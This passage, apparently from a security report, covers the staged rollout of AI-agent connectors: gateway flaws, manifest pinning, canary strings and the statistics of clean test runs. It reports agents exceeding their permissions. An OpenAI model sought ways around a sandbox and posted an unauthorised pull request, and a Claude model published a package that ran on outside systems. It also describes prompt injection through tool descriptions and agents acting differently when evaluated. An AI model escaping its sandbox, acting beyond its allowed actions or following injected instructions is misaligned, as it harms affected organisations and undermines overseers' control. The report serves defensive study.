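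Whoever made the image could therefore give the container full access to the host. The gateway stopped programs inside the container from gaining extra privileges, but this didn't help because the container started with them. An attacker still needed the victim to choose the malicious image or use a catalog that included it. The flaw affected versions from 0.21.0, and Docker fixed it in 0.42.2, which takes only descriptive fields from the label. Docker disclosed the flaw about four weeks after learning of it. Zero Day Initiative's *Docker MCP Plugin OCI Image Label Parsing Argument Injection Remote Code Execution* (2026) dates the original report to 20 May.

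No policy on tool calls could have prevented this attack, because it happened when the server started, before any agent had called a tool.

According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-64443* (2025), an earlier weakness in the same gateway's network modes let a malicious website use a visitor's browser to reach the MCP servers behind the gateway on that visitor's machine. The default mode, which doesn't use the network, was not affected. Another gateway, from the Kuadrant project, let some requests skip the check on the caller's session if they included a shared secret. According to GitLab's *GHSA-g53w-w6mj-hrpp* (2026), the fallback value for this secret was written into the program's code, where anyone could read it.

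Default settings can weaken a gateway even when it has no bugs. Pogorelec warns about two such settings in Tuskira's gateway, one of which lets an administrator create a key without binding it to a profile, so the caller names its own profile in each request. Someone who steals such a key from the bug-sorting agent can request the code-repairing agent's permissions. Binding the key limits the thief to the original agent's permissions, which can be narrow. Tuskira's sample profile for automated build jobs, for example, permits only one tool.

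The other default affects privacy. Tuskira's gateway can carry an agent's traffic to language models as well as to tools, and its demonstration setup stores the text of those requests and replies, up to 1 MiB each. The text may contain source code or customers' messages, which makes the gateway's records a target for theft. One setting turns the storage off. The demonstration setup also permits connections to the host machine for local testing, and Tuskira tells customers to remove this exception on any shared system.

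### One central gateway or checks in several places

Microsoft recommends putting every remote MCP server behind one gateway, so that the company can identify callers, apply rules, limit traffic and keep logs in one place. With a gateway, employees no longer copy GitHub keys into the settings of every agent on every laptop, and an administrator can withdraw an agent's access with one change. Separate checks in each agent would become inconsistent as different teams edited them.

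InfoQ's *Securing MCP in Production* (July 2026), written by someone who runs a system of several agents, argues that a gateway is necessary but can't provide most of the security. It counts more than 30 published vulnerabilities in MCP software during the first 60 days of 2026. Thirteen involved servers that ran part of a tool's input as a command. A gateway would have difficulty catching these, because a user name containing a malicious command can still satisfy the tool's schema. Six more were in testing and management programs that run alongside the MCP traffic.

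A flaw in Microsoft's own Azure MCP Server also supports this argument. An attacker could replace a cloud resource's identifier with a web address, and the server would send its access token to that address. The harmful request started at the server, behind any gateway. Limits on the server's outgoing connections could have stopped it, and a token with fewer permissions would have reduced the damage.

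InfoQ's remaining concern is that a server could change its tools after approval. The proposed defence is manifest pinning. When a company registers a server, the gateway computes a hash of the names, descriptions and parameters of all its tools, then recomputes it whenever the server reconnects or updates. If the hash has changed, the gateway compares the two versions, lets cosmetic changes through and holds the rest for a person to review.

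How well pinning works depends on which changes are treated as cosmetic. A program that compares parameters may classify a reworded description as trivial, but a malicious server can hide instructions for the model in that description. Treating every change of wording as material would be safer but would require more reviews. Pinning also can't detect a server that changes its behaviour but keeps its descriptions, so InfoQ suggests watching which addresses each server contacts. In the author's experience, the alerts became reliable after two to three weeks of normal traffic. Running tools in temporary isolated environments added 50 to 200 milliseconds per call.

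The two positions overlap, since pinning runs at the gateway and Microsoft also restricts its servers' outgoing connections. They differ mainly on how much a company can leave to the gateway, and InfoQ has the better case. An attacker who used the Docker or Kuadrant flaw would have bypassed the gateway's checks, and only limits outside the gateway would still have applied.

For the bug-sorting agent, a GitHub token with narrow permissions can provide one of those limits, and it keeps working if the gateway fails. Many services don't offer such narrow permissions. With email, for example, the gateway alone may have to enforce a rule that an agent can write only to existing customers, so a single flaw or careless default there would remove the limit.

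## Deciding when to add the next connector, 2026

After the bug-sorting agent has worked behind its gateway for three months without a complaint, the company might want it to email customers when their bugs are fixed. The agent earned its good record on GitHub, where a narrow token limited the damage it could do, so the company has to decide how much to rely on that record when considering email access.

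### Advice from six agencies

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), released on 1 May, gives government advice on this question. Six security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States wrote it together, according to CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies.

The agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since dropping a low-value process may carry less risk than automating it. Agents should start with clearly defined tasks and gain access and independence in phases, with continuous evaluation to decide when to extend or reduce their scope. Until security practices and testing methods mature, the agencies want organisations to prioritise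 reversibility and containment over efficiency.

The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs a person's approval. The agencies recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and requiring approval before any high-impact action. Claude Code's auto mode is a borderline case. Its classifier is separate from the agent, and the agencies suggest using a second agent to check new tasks against policy. But when the classifier allows a command, no designer or operator has considered whether that particular command needed a person's approval.

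The agencies don't define "low-risk" or give a threshold for "high impact". They list system resets, the deletion of critical records, and traffic leaving the network as examples of actions that need a checkpoint. Nearly every call to an outside service sends traffic out of the network, so a company that followed the advice literally would need a person's approval each time an agent read a GitHub issue. People soon stop paying attention to such frequent requests. A company can write a narrower definition, but then two companies could both claim to follow the guidance even if one connected email in the first week and the other never did.

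The agencies don't suggest how long a phase should last or how many successful runs justify the next one. They may have had a good reason, because they describe current evaluation methods as sensitive to small changes of wording, dependent on the scenario, and only partly representative of real use. They call reliable validation of agents "nearly impossible" with such methods. That makes it awkward to rely on continuous evaluation to decide when to extend access.

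A tool's risk depends on what else the agent using it can do. In one hypothetical case, a company gives a procurement agent access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only at launch. An attacker who takes over a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow can then do everything the agent can, including changing contracts and approving payments.

### A sequence of stages

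The agencies let each organisation set its own stages. The sequence below, which is not a published standard, combines the agencies' advice with Anthropic's use of fake data, GitHub's previews and caps, and OpenAI's decision to pause a model's access after it misbehaved.

| Stage | Test before it starts | Evidence to collect | Reason to step back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake data | The account holds nothing real, and connections to hosts outside the test fail | Every call the agent makes or attempts; any planted text that leaves | Contact with a real system |
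| File export | The agent works on a copy, and a check catches macros and hidden sheets | Errors that users find after downloading | A file that contains another task's data |
| Reading one repository | The token can't open a second repository, and the agent can't send text out | Refused calls; reactions to planted instructions | A successful read outside the repository |
| Previewed writes | Only people who may read the source material can see the previews | Share of previews that reviewers accept unchanged | Private text or a wrong destination in a preview |
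| Capped writes | The company can afford the worst-case total, and someone has practised undoing a write | Corrections per 100 writes; time until someone notices an error | A harmful write that nobody noticed in time or nobody can undo |
| Services with larger consequences | A named person accepts the remaining risk, and a person approves each irreversible action | Refused approvals; near misses | An irreversible action without approval |

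File export comes before reading a repository because the agent needs no credential to export files. A company would go through the whole table once. For each later service, it would start again with fake data, then move on to reading, previews and capped writes.

Most of the entry tests take minutes. To check the repository limit, for example, someone sends two requests with the agent's token, bypassing the gateway:

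```
GET /repos/acme/website     200 OK
GET /repos/acme/payroll     404 Not Found
```

GitHub answers the second request as if the private repository didn't exist. If the request succeeds, the gateway is the only thing protecting the payroll repository.

It makes sense for people to decide on every expansion of an agent's access and for software to make the first restriction. The agencies recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. Removing access by mistake causes some delay, but granting it by mistake can cause a leak. Before a stage begins, the company should also write down what would be grounds for reducing access, because once a connector is popular, its users will be tempted to explain away each error as a special case.

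### Trials on fake data

Anthropic's advice to run unreviewed tools on fake data first also works for testing an agent. For the bug-sorting agent, a company could create a separate GitHub organisation with two fake repositories, one public and one private. The private repository would contain a made-up salary list and a unique string of characters. Testers would file ordinary bug reports and a few with planted instructions, then search everything the agent sends out for the string.

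Anthropic has used this kind of marker, called a canary string, internally. Staff had shared a working malicious prompt in Slack for discussion, and someone noticed that some internal agents read Slack. They added a canary to the thread so they would find out if an agent picked up the prompt. Searching for an exact string is easy, but it misses leaks that the agent has paraphrased or encoded.

Fake data also doesn't make a trial harmless if the agent can reach real systems. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a software package that Claude Mythos 5 published during a test with fictional targets ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic had told the model it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding with the company that ran the test environment. Anthropic now accepts that an environment containing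 only fictional scenarios "may appear to be low-risk" and still be dangerous. The entry test for fake data therefore has to cover the network as well as the data, and someone has to run it from inside the sandbox rather than rely on a diagram or a vendor's assurance.

Anthropic ran these tests without the safeguards in its public products, and it believes those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. A company that tests a public product probably faces less danger, but it should still check the connections.

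Fake data can distort the results in either direction. The six agencies warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, which could make them look safer than they are. In Anthropic's tests, the models seem to have looked less safe than they are, because they treated real systems as part of the exercise and did things they might otherwise have refused to do.

### What 300 clean runs show

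Suppose the agent gets through 300 test runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of such a result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%. For any number of runs n:

> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If 300 runs produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1%, because a higher true rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The result doesn't mean that the rate is 1% or that it is zero.

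Whether a 1% limit is good enough depends on how often the agent will act and how much a failure costs. The next table applies this limit to three operations at the imaginary company from the earlier connector comparison, using the same invented figures and ignoring any damage that someone undoes. The last column shows how many clean runs would lower the limit on the monthly loss to $2,000.

| Operation | Calls per month | Damage per failure | Monthly loss that 300 clean runs still allow | Clean runs needed for a $2,000 limit |
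|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exporting a file | 1,000 | $200 | $2,000 | 300 |
| Sending an email | 500 | $2,000 | $10,000 | 1,500 |
| Reading a private repository | 5,000 | $50,000 | $2,500,000 | 375,000 |

The $2.5 million is the largest loss the test can't rule out, not a forecast. Proving that the agent rarely fails would take 375,000 tests on one connector, which no company will run. For the private repository, it is much cheaper to reduce the damage a failure can do, for example by removing the agent's ways of sending text out.

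The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. If testers use the same ten bug reports 30 times each, and the agent always handles a given report the same way, they have effectively done only ten tests, and the limit is about 26%.

A run counts as clean only if someone would have noticed a failure. Anthropic's incidents dated back to April 2026, but the company didn't find them until late July, when it reviewed 141,006 old runs after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the three affected organisations, and neither had detected anything. If a company's checks catch only a share d of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after n apparently clean runs becomes 3 / (n × d). With 300 such runs and checks that catch half of all failures, the limit is 2%.

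Finding a failure can take longer than a stage lasts. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, describes an Anthropic incident that went undetected for 72 days and a Google one that took about four months to confirm. A company that adds the next connector after a month with no known failures may have failures from that month that it hasn't found yet.

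Anthropic's review also shows how easily 300 runs can miss rare failures. It found six affected runs, or about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, 300 runs would show no failure about 98.7% of the time. The failures were also unevenly spread, with four of the six in a single scenario. Someone who tested only the scenarios without incidents could have run them thousands of times and found nothing.

### An attacker who keeps trying

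So far the calculation treats failures as accidents that happen at a steady rate. But an attacker can change the approach after a failed attempt and try again. In Anthropic's Gray Swan figures for Claude Opus 4.7, the attack success rate rises from about 0.1% for one attempt to 5–6% for 100 attempts.

A company that tried 300 single attacks on such a model would have about a 74% chance of seeing them all fail. If they did, it would calculate an upper limit of 1% on the attack success rate, which is correct for a single attempt. But an attacker who files 100 issues in a public repository has a success rate five or six times that limit.

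Repetition alone could explain the difference. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of working, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 9.5% of the time, which is more than Anthropic reports. The 0.1% may be rounded up, or some of the benchmark's targets may withstand every attempt while a few are easy to breach. The two figures aren't enough to tell how much an attacker gains by adapting, but they are a good reason to measure the success rate of whole campaigns instead of single attempts.

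To put a 1% upper limit on the success rate of 100-attempt campaigns, testers would need 300 campaigns without a success, or 30,000 attempts. They would be unlikely to get that far. If campaigns succeed 5% of the time, testers have a better than even chance of seeing a success within the first 14, so a short series of persistent attacks is a useful test. Once a campaign succeeds, the company has to plan for an attack that works by limiting what the agent can reach.

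Even 300 failed campaigns would cover only the attacks the testers thought of. An outsider who learns how the company set up its agent can look for the one case its rules handle badly, while an average over many tests gives that case very little weight.

### Whether evidence carries over to the next connector

Some of the GitHub agent's record applies to email. If the same egress proxy has refused every connection to an unlisted host, it will probably keep doing so, because its decision doesn't depend on the agent's task. The same is true of logging, the agent's off switch, and the procedure for revoking a credential, if the company uses them unchanged.

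Much less of the evidence about the model's behaviour applies to the new connector. Choosing the right issue in one repository is different from choosing the right recipient among thousands of customers. An agent that ignored planted instructions in bug reports may follow them in an email that looks like a message from a manager. The developers who caught mistakes in pull requests also won't be reviewing the messages to customers, and the support staff who do may have less time for each one.

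A new connector also changes the risk of the old ones. An agent with five connectors can move data between ten pairs of services. A sixth connector adds five pairs and ten combinations of three. The bug-sorting agent built its good record when it could not send email, so that record doesn't show whether the agent would email a customer something it had read in a private repository. The company has to test the email and GitHub connectors together, as they will run in real use.

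Replacing the model can make old evidence obsolete even when the connectors stay the same. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), earlier models stopped and returned to the user when a sandbox blocked them, while a new model built for very long tasks often kept looking for a way around the block. Months of clean runs with the earlier models would have been weak evidence of how well the sandbox worked. A company should therefore treat a new model like a new connector and repeat at least the fake-data trial. Vendors release models so often that repeating the trial is a burden, and automated tests are probably the only practical way to keep up.

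### Were the early connectors harmless?

During an internal evaluation, the new OpenAI model opened a pull request on a public GitHub repository, although its instructions allowed it to post results only to Slack. Opening a pull request is one of the mildest writes an agent can make, and OpenAI closed this one quickly. But other people working on the same public benchmark had already seen the technique it contained. Several record-breaking entries later cited the pull request, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

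Someone could undo both the disclosure and Claude's publication of a package, but not their effects. The disclosure seems to have done OpenAI little harm, since the technique improved a score on an open benchmark, but a customer list would have spread just as fast. The package was available for only about an hour, and 15 systems ran it in that time.

The two incidents are indirect evidence about connectors. Neither company had approved a connector for what its model did, so the incidents don't suggest that properly limited GitHub connectors often cause harm. They are better evidence that an agent can affect more than its approved connectors allow if the sandbox fails or its network settings aren't what everyone believes they are.

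Wider counts of incidents can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody has published the total number of runs. Mitiga's co-founder, whose company sells security services to potential victims, says OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October 2026, and that about half of them reached an outside party. He estimates the true number of cases at over 80.

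### Stepping back and starting again

OpenAI paused internal access to its model in response to the model's behaviour. It built new evaluations from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that follows each task from start to finish and can pause it. OpenAI then re-ran a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI restored limited access. It reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

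OpenAI gives no numbers for these re-runs. It rated every action the safeguards missed as low-severity, but one was a command that could have ended every process the model was allowed to stop if it had not timed out. A company that rates such an event by its outcome will underestimate the danger. A more cautious company would consider what would have happened if the command had run, and would let near misses trigger a step back too.

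NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which the American standards institute published on 16 October with two security agencies, contains more detailed advice on restarting. Its ten voluntary practices concern "super intelligence", which is the Trump administration's term for AI, as MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains. NIST wrote them mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises what should happen before an agent resumes work:

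1. The organisation rebuilds the system from copies it has verified, and fixes or reports any flaw the agent exploited.
2. It confirms that monitoring, logs, network allowlists, permission limits and the means of shutting the agent down all work.
3. It checks that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.
4. It records the decision to restart and the risk it has accepted.

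Replaying a recorded call once is enough to test a control that gives the same answer every time, such as a gateway rule that now refuses calls naming a second repository. But a model may behave differently on each run, and OpenAI points out that its re-runs did not always reproduce the original action. One clean replay with a model therefore shows almost nothing, because the exact 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is still 95%.

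NIST's definition of a control incident would also miss many of the failures that matter for connectors. It covers only actions that neither the operator nor an attacker directed, so it excludes leaks caused by prompt injection. That may suit a laboratory studying how its models behave, but a company that connects an agent to GitHub should go back a stage after a leak whether or not an attacker directed it, since the damage is the same.

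The Mitiga co-founder adds that NIST's list of layers to monitor omits the tokens and accounts through which a deployed agent acts. He recommends keeping logs from the services that receive the agent's requests, because the agent doesn't write those logs. For the bug-sorting agent, that means comparing GitHub's record of changes with the gateway's log. A change that appears only in GitHub's record has bypassed the gateway.

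On 2 November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a meeting of more than 400 participants and listed NIST's general incident response guidelines as something to update. Until NIST updates them, companies that only deploy agents have little official advice addressed to them on when to restore an agent's access.

### The cost of waiting

Adding connectors in careful stages can increase risk if employees don't wait for the approved ones. Someone who needs help with customer emails today can paste them into a personal AI account or connect the company mailbox to an unreviewed tool. That connection has no wrapper, keeps no log the company can read, and may use the employee's full credential.

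A rough calculation shows when this matters. Suppose an unapproved connection is ten times as risky as an approved one. Waiting then increases the total risk during the delay as soon as more than a tenth of the people who would have used the approved connector choose an unapproved one instead. The factor of ten is invented, and a company would have to look through its own network logs to estimate how many people do this. Waiting also has a cost when everyone obeys. Anthropic argues that as agents become able to do the work of a person or a team, the cost of not deploying them grows until it outweighs the risk, as long as companies can make the products safe. (Anthropic sells agents, but it also held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it judged the possible damage too high.)

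There is also a case for adding fewer connectors. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) reports that attackers now use AI agents, which can search a company's old interfaces and repository history with little effort. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems concludes that companies should have to justify every plugin and vendor integration. Staff demand can be a justification, but it may be a weak one for a connector that few people would use.

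The best reply to the objection is to move quickly where mistakes would do little damage. A company can open file export and read access to one repository within days, and save the long tests for connectors that can do lasting harm. Employees are less likely to look for other tools if an approved one already does most of what they want. For the customer emails, the agent could write each message to a file, without access to the mailbox, and an employee could check and send it. The company would also learn how often employees have to correct the text or the recipient, which it could not learn from three months of sorting bugs.
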